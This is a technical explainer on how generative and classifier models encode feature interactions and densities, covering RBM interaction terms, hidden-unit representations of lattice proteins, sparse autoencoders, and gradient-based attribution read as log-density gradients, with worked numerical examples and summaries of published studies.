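log p(v) = C + Σ_i a_i v_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij v_i v_j + Σ_{i<j<k} T_ijk v_i v_j v_k + …

The constant C is the log-probability of the configuration with all features at 0, and the energy is the rest of the sum with its signs reversed. A product such as v_1v_2 is nonzero only when both features are 1. With d features, the sum has 2^d − 1 terms after the constant, which is enough to describe any such distribution exactly.

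Take the two-pixel image whose energy is 0 when the pixels match and 2 when they differ. If 1 stands for white, then

log p(v) = C − 2v_1 − 2v_2 + 4v_1v_2

Each pixel is white half of the time. When both pixels are white, the coupling of 4 cancels the two single terms, so a white image is as probable as a black one. Someone who looked only at the single terms would wrongly conclude that white pixels make an image improbable.

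A coupling can also be defined without assuming any form for the model. Beentjes and Khamseh (2020), in *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning*, use a ratio of four probabilities, whose logarithm is

J_12 = log [p(1,1) p(0,0) / (p(1,0) p(0,1))]

with all other features held at 0. A matching image is exp(2) times as probable as a non-matching one, so the formula gives 2 + 2 = 4 for the two-pixel image. The normalizing constant cancels, and four energies are enough to calculate a coupling. A three-way interaction is the change in the coupling between two features when a third goes from 0 to 1, which takes eight energies. An interaction among n features takes 2^n.

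Estimating interactions from data is harder. For two pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit, the formula requires examples in which all the other pixels are black, and no collection of digits contains enough of those. When the two features depend directly on only a few others, Beentjes and Khamseh require only those few to be 0. The all-zero configuration is still a baseline, and a different baseline can give a different coupling.

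### How a hidden unit creates interactions

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has two layers. Its visible units hold the input features, and its hidden units are extra variables that the data do not specify. Weights connect visible units to hidden units, but no weights connect units in the same layer. When the hidden units are also 0 or 1, the joint distribution is

p(v, h) = (1/Z) exp(Σ_i b_i v_i + Σ_μ c_μ h_μ + Σ_{i,μ} w_iμ v_i h_μ)

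where b_i and c_μ are biases and w_iμ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit μ. To find the probability of v alone, we sum over the possible values of the hidden units. A single hidden unit contributes exp(0) = 1 when it is off and exp(c + Σ_i w_i v_i) when it is on, so

log p(v) = constant + Σ_i b_i v_i + log[1 + exp(c + Σ_i w_i v_i)]

The last logarithm does not separate into a sum of one term per visible unit. For example, suppose the hidden unit has a bias of −2 and a weight of 2 to each of two visible units, whose own biases are 0.

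| v_1, v_2 | Input to the hidden unit | Last logarithm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −2 | 0.127 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.15 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.15 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2.127 | 0.62 |

Each single term is 0.693 − 0.127 = 0.566. The coupling is 2.127 − 0.693 − 0.693 + 0.127 = 0.87, even though no weight connects the two visible units. When v_1 is 1 rather than 0, the hidden unit is more likely to be on, which raises the probability that v_2 is 1 from 0.64 to 0.81. In *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*, Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017) describe hidden units as common inputs that explain why visible units vary together.

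Connecting a third visible unit to the hidden unit with the same weight of 2 adds a three-way interaction of −0.41. Turning on the third unit lowers the coupling between the other two from 0.87 to 0.46, because the hidden unit is then probably on already and a further input raises its activation probability less.

The size of these terms depends on how we code the features. Let s_i = 2v_i − 1, so that the values are −1 and 1. The two-unit example becomes

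log p(s) = constant + 0.5s_1 + 0.5s_2 + 0.217s_1s_2

All four probabilities stay the same, but the coupling falls from 0.87 to a quarter of that. Recoding can also create lower-order terms. The product v_1v_2v_3 is a pure three-way interaction in 0/1 coding, but in ±1 coding it equals (1 + s_1)(1 + s_2)(1 + s_3)/8, which contains single, pairwise and three-way terms of equal size. A statement that a model relies mostly on pairwise interactions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the coding.

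### Other kinds of hidden unit

Bulso and Roudi (2021), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, derive the interactions for any type of hidden unit. Let K(q) be the logarithm that remains after summing or integrating over a hidden unit with input q, shifted so that K(0) = 0. For three visible units with weights w_1, w_2 and w_3, one hidden unit contributes

- K(w_1) to the single term of the first unit
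- K(w_1 + w_2) − K(w_1) − K(w_2) to the coupling of the first two
- K(w_1 + w_2 + w_3) − K(w_1 + w_2) − K(w_1 + w_3) − K(w_2 + w_3) + K(w_1) + K(w_2) + K(w_3) to the three-way interaction.

Their four types of hidden unit differ in the values they can take, and therefore in how their activity grows with the input. The names in brackets refer to this growth. With three weights of 2 and a bias of −2, the formulas give:

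| Hidden unit | Single term | Coupling | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (step) | 0.57 | 0.87 | −0.41 |
| Any real number (linear) | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Any positive number (ReLU) | 1.09 | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| A count 0, 1, 2, … (exponential) | 0.86 | 5.52 | 35.3 |

The linear unit has a Gaussian distribution, for which K is quadratic, so it produces no interactions beyond pairwise couplings. Bulso and Roudi use a theorem from 1939 to show that for any other type of hidden unit, K is not a polynomial, and a typical set of weights produces interactions of every order. The connections can still limit the order, since s visible units can interact only if some hidden unit connects to all of them.

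When a model has several hidden units, their contributions add up and can cancel. Bulso and Roudi built an RBM with three visible and four hidden units whose single-feature terms and pairwise couplings cancel, leaving only a three-way interaction. Two large weights on one hidden unit therefore don't prove that the model as a whole couples those two features.

### Which interactions do trained RBMs learn?

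When weights are small, an interaction among s features is roughly proportional to w^s, where w is the typical weight, so interactions shrink quickly as their order s rises. Bulso and Roudi trained RBMs on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with each of the 784 pixels set to black or white. They measured the strength of the terms created by the hidden units in step, ReLU and exponential RBMs with 400 or 1,200 hidden units. The typical strength fell by a factor of roughly 30 from single terms to couplings, and again from couplings to three-way interactions, except in the step RBM with 400 hidden units. They did not report higher orders for these networks.

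The linear RBM had the highest likelihood on test images with up to about 400 hidden units, although it can represent only single terms and couplings. It stopped improving beyond 100, and the exponential RBM did best with more than 400. Bulso and Roudi conclude that the trained models are essentially low-order.

This conclusion holds for individual terms but less clearly for their sum. A digit with 100 white pixels activates 4,950 couplings and 161,700 three-way interactions, so small terms could add up. Cocco and colleagues also judged pairwise models less favourably, finding that samples from RBMs with step or ReLU units looked like real digits, while a linear RBM did not fit the data as well.

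Bulso and Roudi note that the training procedure favours small weights, so the pattern may reflect the training as much as the digits. To examine this possibility, di Sarra and Roudi (2026) ask in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* how common "decaying" models are among RBMs with random weights. They call a model decaying if its average squared interaction falls with every increase in order.

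For exponential hidden units, the average interaction of order s is proportional to (average of e^w − 1)^s. It grows with order when the average of e^w exceeds 2, for example if all weights are above 0.69. Among 500 random RBMs, nearly all had interactions that decayed with order when the weights varied little. As the weights varied more, the share of RBMs with decaying interactions dropped for exponential units but stayed high for step and ReLU units.

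Next, di Sarra and Roudi trained small RBMs on distributions they had constructed. One target had three visible units and only a three-way interaction, with a strength of about 1. Starting from weights close to zero, all four types of RBM instead learned a distribution in which the three units were nearly independent. At least some of these types can represent the target with the right weights, but di Sarra and Roudi suggest that training rarely finds them because decaying models are much more common.

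A simpler reason may be that learning the interaction improves the fit very little. In the target distribution, each unit is on with a probability of 0.59, and all three are on together with a probability of 0.28. Three independent units, each on with a probability of 0.59, miss the target by only 1.9% of its entropy, close to the error of about 2% that di Sarra and Roudi report. The initial weights also matter. When they are near zero, a hidden unit's activity barely depends on the input, so once the visible biases fit the data, the gradient for the weights is almost zero.

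An RBM with exponential units recovered the three-way interaction much better when training started from large, varied weights. Step and ReLU networks started from the same distribution of weights still learned decaying models. This supports the claim that the type of hidden unit matters, although di Sarra and Roudi chose the starting weights to suit exponential units. The main training tests also used only three visible units, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST image. For now, a low-order RBM is weak evidence that the data lack higher-order interactions.

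### Prototypes, intricate codes and parts

A list of 300,000 couplings does not help anyone see why a digit is probable. The hidden units may give a shorter description. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, distinguish three regimes by how many hidden units are strongly active for a typical configuration:

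- In the prototypical regime, about one hidden unit is strongly active. Its weights resemble a complete example, like the centre of a cluster.
- In the intricate regime, a large share of the hidden units are weakly active. Together they carry information about the configuration, but the weights of a single unit have no simple meaning.
- In the compositional regime, several hidden units are strongly active and the others are nearly silent. The weights of each unit resemble a part, and different selections of parts produce different configurations.

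The compositional regime is useful because units can be combined in many ways. A model with 100 prototypes can describe 100 kinds of configuration. If any ten of 100 units can be active together, there are about 17 trillion combinations, though not all of them will be probable.

Cocco and colleagues found this regime in an RBM with 400 ReLU units that they trained on MNIST. The weights of individual units looked like pen strokes, and only about a tenth of the weights were clearly different from zero. Each image strongly activated around 20 units. A digit is therefore probable under this model partly because its pixels form several strokes the model has learned. This evidence comes from inspecting weights and activations without changing either.

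Tubiana and colleagues explain the regimes by how much the hidden units overlap in the visible units they connect to. Two hidden units with a large overlap tend to suppress each other, so either one unit is strongly active or all stay weak. Sparse weights reduce the overlap, which lets several hidden units be strongly active at once. For example, if each hidden unit connects to a random tenth of 784 pixels, it connects to about 78 pixels and shares only about 8 of them with any other hidden unit. Their mathematical analysis, which assumes random weights, shows that sparsity is enough to produce the compositional regime, but not that it is necessary.

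### What hidden units revealed in model proteins

Checking whether hidden units correspond to real interactions requires data whose interactions are known. Tubiana and colleagues used lattice proteins, simplified chains of 27 amino acids that fold inside a cube of 3 by 3 by 3 positions. Each of the 103,406 possible folds brings different amino acids into contact, and a table of physical energies determines how strongly they attract or repel each other. The probability that a sequence takes a given fold follows from its energy in that fold compared with its energies in all the others.

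They generated 36,000 sequences with a probability above 0.995 of taking one chosen fold, then trained an RBM with 100 hidden units and a penalty that favours sparse weights. The RBM received the sequences but not the fold.

One hidden unit had large weights on sites 3 and 26, which touch in the folded structure. Its input was strongly positive when site 3 had a positive charge and site 26 a negative one, and strongly negative for the reverse. Both cases raised the log-probability, because the unit's contribution grows roughly with the square of its input. Neither charge at site 3 is favourable by itself, but the model gives a higher probability to opposite charges at the two sites, as one would expect for sites that touch.

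Other units represented larger combinations. One had its main weights on two sites where cysteines, a type of amino acid, form a bridge. Another covered five neighbouring sites with alternating charges. A third linked groups of sites that are far apart in the fold, and its weights implied that sites 1 and 26 often carry the same charge. These sites touch in a competing fold, where equal charges repel each other. A combination can therefore be probable because it makes the wrong fold less stable.

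Tubiana and colleagues compared the RBM with other methods that also learned 100 features. For each feature with large weights on exactly two or three sites, they checked whether those sites were in contact.

| Method | Two-site features that match contacts | Three-site features that match |
|---|---|---|
| RBM | 47 of 49 | 16 of 18 |
| Variational autoencoder, linear encoder | 8 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| Variational autoencoder, nonlinear encoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
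| Sparse autoencoder trained on noisy inputs | 20 of 29 | 7 of 19 |
| Sparse principal component analysis | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |

Only 28 of the 351 possible pairs of sites are in contact, so random pairs would match about 8% of the time. Some of the 47 matches are repeats, because several units represent the same pair. At sites 3 and 26, for example, one unit represents opposite charges and another separates charged from water-repelling amino acids. The variational autoencoders were just as accurate for pairs but found far fewer, because only about 20 of their 100 hidden variables affected the sequence.

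The RBM's hidden units are interpretable partly because of the sparsity penalty. Without it, the RBM was in the intricate regime, and its units were hard to relate to contacts. Adding a moderate penalty lowered the likelihood of test sequences only slightly. Many RBMs thus fit the data about equally well, and the penalty selects one that people can interpret. Tubiana and colleagues take the small drop in likelihood as a sign that the sequences are built from parts, since the same penalty would harm the fit for data clustered around prototypes.

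### Designing sequences by fixing a hidden unit

A match between weights and contacts shows that the model has learned the contacts, but not what a unit does when the model generates a sequence. To find out, Tubiana and colleagues fixed the unit that links the distant groups at a high or low value and let the RBM generate sequences. The two settings gave sequences with opposite charges at the five sites involved.

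The designed sequences differed from the closest training sequence at about 40% of positions and still had a high probability of taking the right fold. Sampling from the squared distribution, which favours the most probable sequences, produced some with a higher folding probability than any in the training data.

Fixing the hidden unit is an intervention on the model, and it shows that the unit controls the charges in generated sequences. In an RBM, though, fixing a unit is mathematically the same as selecting samples in which the unit has that value. The other hidden units also shift, so the result includes their influence. The folding probabilities come from the formula that also produced the training data, and no one synthesized a molecule.

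For real proteins, Tubiana and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which they related hidden units to the length of a loop, to what a protein binds, or to how distant parts of it influence each other. Cocco and colleagues describe a similar result from a pairwise model of trypsin inhibitors, a family of small proteins. Two of the learned patterns each had large values at just two sites, which were far apart along the chain but joined by a cysteine bridge in the folded protein. The known structure confirms the match, but this evidence is again correlational.

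### Why latent factors are not unique

In a linear RBM, the data may determine little about individual hidden units. Suppose hidden unit A has weights of 1 and 1 to two visible units, and B has weights of 1 and 0. Rotating the hidden variables by 45 degrees gives A the weights 1.41 and 0.71, and B the weights 0 and 0.71, so B now affects only the second visible unit instead of only the first. The coupling between the visible units is 1 in both cases (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 and 1.41 × 0.71 + 0 × 0.71), and with suitable biases every probability also stays the same. Bulso and Roudi note that higher-order interactions can remove this ambiguity in RBMs with ReLU or exponential units.

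The same problem affects deeper models. In a variational autoencoder, the hidden variables z are also called latent factors, and a network called the decoder turns them into an image:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

Usually p(z) is a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Researchers call a model "disentangled" if each coordinate corresponds to one property of the image. Suppose z_1 controls size and z_2 controls horizontal position. Define

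u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and u_2 = (z_1 − z_2)/√2

The new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first converts u back to z generates the same distribution of images as the original, but changing u_1 alone changes both size and position. Unlabelled images, however many there are, cannot show which decoder is correct, because both give every image the same density.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for any distribution with independent continuous coordinates, not just Gaussians, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. One can convert each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotate the resulting vector, and convert back, much as Le Lan and Dinh do to exchange the densities of two points. Disentanglement therefore requires assumptions beyond the fit to the data, such as a few labels, a restricted decoder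 or a preference for sparse weights.

Latent factors can still be useful despite the proof. Anyone can change one coordinate, run the decoder and see what happens to the image. This intervention shows how the coordinate affects that decoder's output. The proof rules out only the further claim that the coordinate must be one of the separate causes behind the data.

### Changing units and directions in image generators

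Researchers can also intervene on the hidden units of a generator. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks that produce pictures of scenes. They began with a correlation, looking for hidden units whose activation maps overlapped with regions that another network labelled as trees, doors or other objects, and then changed the activations of those units. Setting the tree units to zero removed trees from generated pictures of churches, and the network filled in what might stand behind them. Activating door units added a door to a building but generally not to the sky, so the effect of these units depends on the rest of the picture.

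A concept can also correspond to a direction that involves many units. *GANSpace* (2020) by Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues finds the directions in which a generator's activations vary most, then moves along these candidate directions to test what each one changes, for example the viewpoint or the lighting.

These experiments do not show what makes a picture probable. A generative adversarial network does not provide a density to evaluate, and a unit that produces trees could do so in both common and rare pictures. Connecting a unit with probability would require measuring how often the network generates pictures with trees without intervention.

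### Sparse autoencoders

In large models, single hidden units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder looks for more interpretable directions. It approximates a vector of activations a by a short sum,

a ≈ d_0 + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

where d_1, d_2, … are learned directions and the amounts f_k are zero or positive. Training minimizes the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the amounts, so most of them are zero for any one input. As in the protein RBM, sparsity is an added assumption that selects one description among many.

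Researchers usually name a direction by looking at the inputs for which f_k is largest, which is correlational evidence. To test the name, they change f_k and run the rest of the network. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When they set f_k for this direction to ten times its usual maximum, the model produced statements that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction can affect the output, but at a value that never occurs in normal use. Because language models also provide log p(x), one can instead set an ordinary value of f_k to zero and measure how the log-probability of the actual text changes, which comes closer to showing what made the text probable.

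*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) by Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi reports both correlational and interventional evidence. The directions active at the very start of noise removal already predicted much of the final layout, and changing them early altered the layout. Changes halfway through affected the style but no longer the layout, and late changes affected only fine texture. The effect of changing a direction can therefore depend on the noise level.

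Two results from 2025 give reasons for caution about such directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their directions. The directions are therefore not a unique list of the model's concepts, just as latent factors are not unique. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues found that asking for a concept in the prompt steered language models towards it better than sparse autoencoders did. A direction that steers poorly can still be useful for explanation, but poor steering weakens the claim that the direction's name describes what it does.

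### Predicting a diffusion model from locality and symmetry

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) uses two restrictions on a network's architecture to derive what the trained network should generate, instead of searching it for features.

A denoiser that fits a finite training set perfectly can only reproduce its training images. At each noise level, it compares the whole noisy image with every training image and moves towards a weighted average of them, with more weight on the closest ones. As the noise falls, one training image dominates the average. Real convolutional networks differ because each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it (locality), and the network applies the same calculation at every position (translation symmetry).

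Under these restrictions, the best denoiser compares the patch around each pixel with all patches of the same size in the training images, wherever they occur, and averages the central pixels of those that match. Different parts of a new image can therefore be based on different training images. Suppose the training set contains only two two-pixel images, one all black and one all white, and each patch is a single pixel. The unrestricted denoiser can generate only those two images. Because no patch contains both pixels, the local denoiser treats them separately and loses the coupling between them, so it can also generate a black pixel next to a white one.

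The theory may explain why such models can produce a garment with three sleeves. Each sleeve matches training patches, but the patches are too small to contain the whole garment, so they don't limit the number of sleeves.

Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory's images with those that trained convolutional networks produced from the same noise. They chose the patch size for each noise level to suit the network, and the theory then accounted for more than 90% of the variation between pixels in a typical image on several datasets of small images. The theory predicts the complete output and traces each part of an image to training patches, rather than correlating a unit with a concept or intervening on a unit. The match was weaker for networks with attention layers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image.

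## How a classifier's gradients describe a density

Many attribution methods explain a single logit, although softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A map of one logit can therefore show features that have no effect on the prediction. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) argue that such a map describes a density model of the images in a class, which can be defined from the classifier's logits.

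### Same predictions, different gradients

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, and neither does adding a function g(x) that varies with the input, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels at each input. Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits x_1 and −x_1, and we add 10x_2 to both. At the input (2, 1):

| | Original | With 10x_2 added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2 and −2 | 12 and 8 |
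| Probability of class 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gradient of the first logit | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Gradient of the difference between logits | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The two classifiers agree on every input, but a saliency map of the first logit marks x_2 as irrelevant in one and as the dominant feature in the other. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives attributions of (2, 0) for the first classifier and (2, 10) for the second. Both satisfy completeness, since the first logit rises by 2 in the first classifier and by 12 in the second.

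Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added the same term to every logit of VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The term was 10 times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer. In their example pictures, the region highlighted by Grad-CAM maps of the logits moved to the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The network's output probabilities did not change, and neither did the Grad-CAM maps of those probabilities. Further training would not repair the logit maps, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero.

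Explaining the probability avoids the problem. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive its gradient:

∇P(i | x) = P(i | x) · [∇f_i(x) − Σ_j P(j | x) ∇f_j(x)]

The bracket compares class i with a weighted average of all the classes, so any term that the logits share cancels. However, the gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident. In the two-class example, the probability of class 1 is 0.99995 at x_1 = 5, and its derivative is 0.00009, while the difference between the logits still has a derivative of 2.

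Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and usually saw little change in the maps. For methods that use the gradient at a single input, this is unavoidable because taking the logarithm only divides the whole gradient by P(i | x).

Even the gradients of probabilities are not completely reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can change its derivatives a lot. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 that oscillates fast enough changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by as much as 10.

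### Reading the logits as log-densities

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, why do those of ordinary networks often highlight the object? Srinivas and Fleuret look for the answer in a density, which they obtain in three steps:

1. Treat exp(f_i(x)) as an unnormalized joint density of the image and the class: p(x, i) = exp(f_i(x))/Z, where Z is the integral over all images, summed over classes.
2. Divide by p(x) = Σ_j exp(f_j(x))/Z to get the probability of class i given x. Z cancels, leaving the usual softmax.
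3. Divide p(x, i) by the overall probability of class i to get p(x | i). Neither this probability nor Z depends on x, so the logit gradient is a log-density gradient: ∇f_i(x) = ∇ log p(x | i).

Steps 2 and 3 are algebra. Step 1 is an interpretation, and ordinary training gives no reason to believe it. Training only fits the softmax probabilities to the labels, and adding the same non-constant function g(x) to every logit changes the joint density without changing those probabilities. The joint density may not exist at all. For example, if a logit equals x_1 and x_1 can be any real number, the integral of exp(x_1) is infinite, although this isn't a problem for pixels with a limited range.

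The photograph of a horse in long grass had the logits 4, 2 and 1, and the version with a plain surface had 2.5, 0.5 and 1. The exponentials sum to 64.7 and 16.5, so under this reading the photograph with grass is 3.9 times as probable. But we could add 3 to every logit whenever the surface is plain, which would change no predictions but would make the plain version about five times as probable as the one with grass.

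Since f_i(x) = log P(i | x) + log p(x) + log Z, the logit gradient has two parts:

∇f_i(x) = ∇ log P(i | x) + ∇ log p(x)

The first part shows which changes to the image would make the network more certain of class i. The second part, which is the same for every class, shows which changes would make the image more probable under the implied density. Adding g changes only the second part.

### Changing the implied density

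Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look meaningful when the implied density resembles the true density of images in each class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and added a term to the loss that should make the two densities more alike.

The term comes from score matching, a way to fit a density without computing Z. For the correct class i, it is the average over the training images of

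trace(∇²f_i(x)) + ½ ‖∇f_i(x)‖²

where the trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel. Minimizing the first part makes the log-density curve downwards around the training images, and minimizing the second makes it flat at the images themselves. For example, suppose one feature has mean 0 and variance 4, and the model's log-density is −ax²/2 plus a constant. The average of the expression is −a + 2a², which is smallest at a = 1/4. This is the value for a Gaussian with variance 4, as it should be.

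Second derivatives take a lot of computation for images. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore estimate the trace by adding Gaussian noise v of standard deviation σ to the image and averaging 2[f_i(x + v) − f_i(x)]/σ². They also penalize very large traces, because otherwise the density can collapse into infinitely narrow spikes at the training images.

They compared this network with three others: an ordinary network, one with a penalty only on the size of the gradient, and one trained with "anti-score-matching", which increases the trace to make the density worse. To judge the densities, they started from random inputs, changed them to increase a logit, and checked how often a separately trained classifier assigned the results to the intended class.

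| Network | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

To test the gradients as explanations, they replaced the pixels that had the smallest derivatives with the image's average value and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell least for networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty, and most for those trained with anti-score-matching. Because some networks may tolerate altered pixels better than others, they also used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace in images given to a single ordinary network, and the methods ranked in a similar order.

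These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but also with a simpler one, that smoother networks have clearer gradients. The gradient penalty does not fit a density, yet it produced more recognizable images than score matching did. Fitting the density also did not help reliably. In a search over 20 settings of the score-matching term, the best setting had 85.64% of its images recognized and an accuracy of 75.37%, but seven settings had fewer images recognized than the ordinary network.

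The second pixel test is harder to interpret. Gradients from the score-matched network identified the pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. The score-matched gradients may just be less noisy, or they may show where objects usually are, which would help with any reasonable classifier.

The ordinary network's density was also poor, since on average it was higher for images with added noise than for the real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why an ordinary network's implied density should resemble the data at all, and suggest that the usual training algorithm may favour small gradients.

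### Why robust models have readable gradients

A robust classifier keeps nearly the same output when its input changes slightly. Adversarial training can produce one by training the network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it. The gradients of robust classifiers often resemble recognizable objects. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation.

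Some researchers assume that natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small change to an image has a part along the surface, which leads to another natural image, and a part at right angles to it. If a model responds mostly to the first part, its gradient must lie mostly along the surface. For example, suppose the two pixels in every natural image have equal values, and a model has the gradient (3, 1). This splits into (2, 2) along the line of natural images and (1, −1) at right angles to it. The squared lengths are 8 and 2, so 20% of the model's response to small random noise comes from the direction away from the line.

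It is harder to explain why robust training should reduce that percentage, since a gradient penalty treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart, but can lose sensitivity in the other directions without misclassifying any natural image. They do not prove this for neural networks.

Their experiments support it. On CIFAR-10, moderate robust training reduced the networks' sensitivity to changes away from the surface, while sensitivity to changes along it stayed about the same. They also compared the classifiers' gradients with the log-density gradients of a diffusion model, using a measure of how similar two images look to people. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked, and then fell. With too much robust training, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the surface, and their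 accuracy dropped steeply.

But a classifier and a density should not have the same gradients. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier ignores "distractors", such as a background that is independent of the class. The log-density of images in a class still depends on the background, because an implausible one makes the whole image improbable. A close match with the diffusion model therefore shows that a gradient resembles natural images, not that it highlights the evidence for a class. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the best classifier.

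A separate test of distractors added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network. This is better evidence that robust gradients point to the relevant part of an image, although real photographs rarely separate so clearly into relevant and irrelevant parts.

Other researchers now use the gradients of robust classifiers. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to steer image generation towards a class, and cites Srinivas and Fleuret's result as a reason not to rely on a standard one. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to measure distances between images in searching for realistic changes that alter a prediction.

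### What a class prototype shows

Activation maximization searches for an input that maximizes a logit. Simonyan and colleagues used it to picture what a network associates with a class. If the logit is a log-density, gradient ascent leads to a mode, a point where the class's density is higher than at all nearby points. Adding the right amount of noise at each step would instead produce samples from the density. Even if the density is exactly right, a mode can be as unrepresentative as the sequence of 100 heads or the cartoons that Karczewski and colleagues found.

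Prototypes from an ordinary network usually look like noise, so researchers add an image prior, a term log q(x) that favours natural-looking pictures. For example, a classifier with one input feature x might have the logits −(x − 4)²/2 and −(x + 4)²/2. The first logit is largest at x = 4. Adding the log of a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1 moves the maximum to x = 2, and reducing the variance to 1/3 moves it to x = 1. The probability of the first class has no maximum because it keeps rising with x.

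We can also add log q(x) to all the logits without changing any prediction. The prototype with the prior is therefore the ordinary prototype of another classifier that makes the same predictions. The predictions do not determine which picture is the "true" prototype, and a realistic one may look realistic because of the prior.

Maximizing the probability instead of the logit removes this ambiguity, but the resulting image can look even less like a photograph. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) started from noise and searched for images that a network would classify as "car" with a probability above 0.9. For a standard network, the results were still unstructured noise. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found that images CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom" also looked like noise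 to people. Such images show that a network can assign an image a label that no person would, but they don't show which features it uses in real photographs.

### Deletion tests on logits

When a deletion test, which removes pixels to check an attribution, measures the change in a logit, that change equals the logarithm of a density ratio, as Srinivas and Fleuret show:

f_i(x′) − f_i(x) = log [p(x′ | i) / p(x | i)]

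where x′ is the altered image. The test therefore measures how much less probable the image becomes under the implied density of the class, which can differ from how much less certain the classifier becomes.

In the two-class example with input (2, 1), replacing only x_1 with 0 lowers the first logit by 2 in both versions of the classifier. Replacing only x_2 with 0 doesn't change that logit in the original, but lowers it by 10 in the version with the added term. A test on logits would therefore rank x_2 above x_1 in that version, and an attribution method that made the same mistake would score well. In both versions, replacing x_1 lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.98 to 0.5, while replacing x_2 leaves it at 0.98. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that a deletion test always include the change in probability or accuracy.

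### Training the density as well

Grathwohl and colleagues turned the interpretation into a training goal. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, is an ordinary classifier network with the energy

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(f_i(x))

The classifier learns to maximize log P(i | x) + log p(x) for each labelled image. The first term is the usual classification objective. For the second, the training algorithm generates images from the current model by following the log-density gradient for 20 steps with a little noise, then adjusts the weights to lower the energy of real images and raise that of generated ones. Adding 10x_2 to every logit would change the density, which the objective now includes, so the data can determine the part of the logits that ordinary training leaves free.

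On CIFAR-10, the JEM had an accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Much of the loss came from removing batch normalization, which rescales activations. That change alone reduced the accuracy to 93.6%. The JEM was harder to mislead with small changes to an image than a standard network, but often easier to mislead than adversarially trained networks. When Grathwohl and colleagues searched for images that the JEM would classify as cars with high confidence, the resulting images had visible features of cars.

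The JEM generated worse images than dedicated generative models did. It scored 38.4 on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones, while the dedicated models scored about 25 (lower is better). Training also regularly broke down, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it with different settings.

Knopov (2026) repeated the experiment in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* and reached 92.88% accuracy and an FID of 44.46. But all four training runs, including two with a modified sampling method, collapsed after 115 to 132 passes through the data.

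Knopov also checked whether the model gives CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers, which many generative models fail to do. Grathwohl and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.67 and described the JEM as consistently better at this. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, Knopov measured the AUROC at 14 points during training, and half of the values were below 0.5, worse than guessing. One run improved to 0.61, while the other fluctuated around 0.5. Training the density explicitly therefore doesn't guarantee that log p(x) ranks images the way we want.

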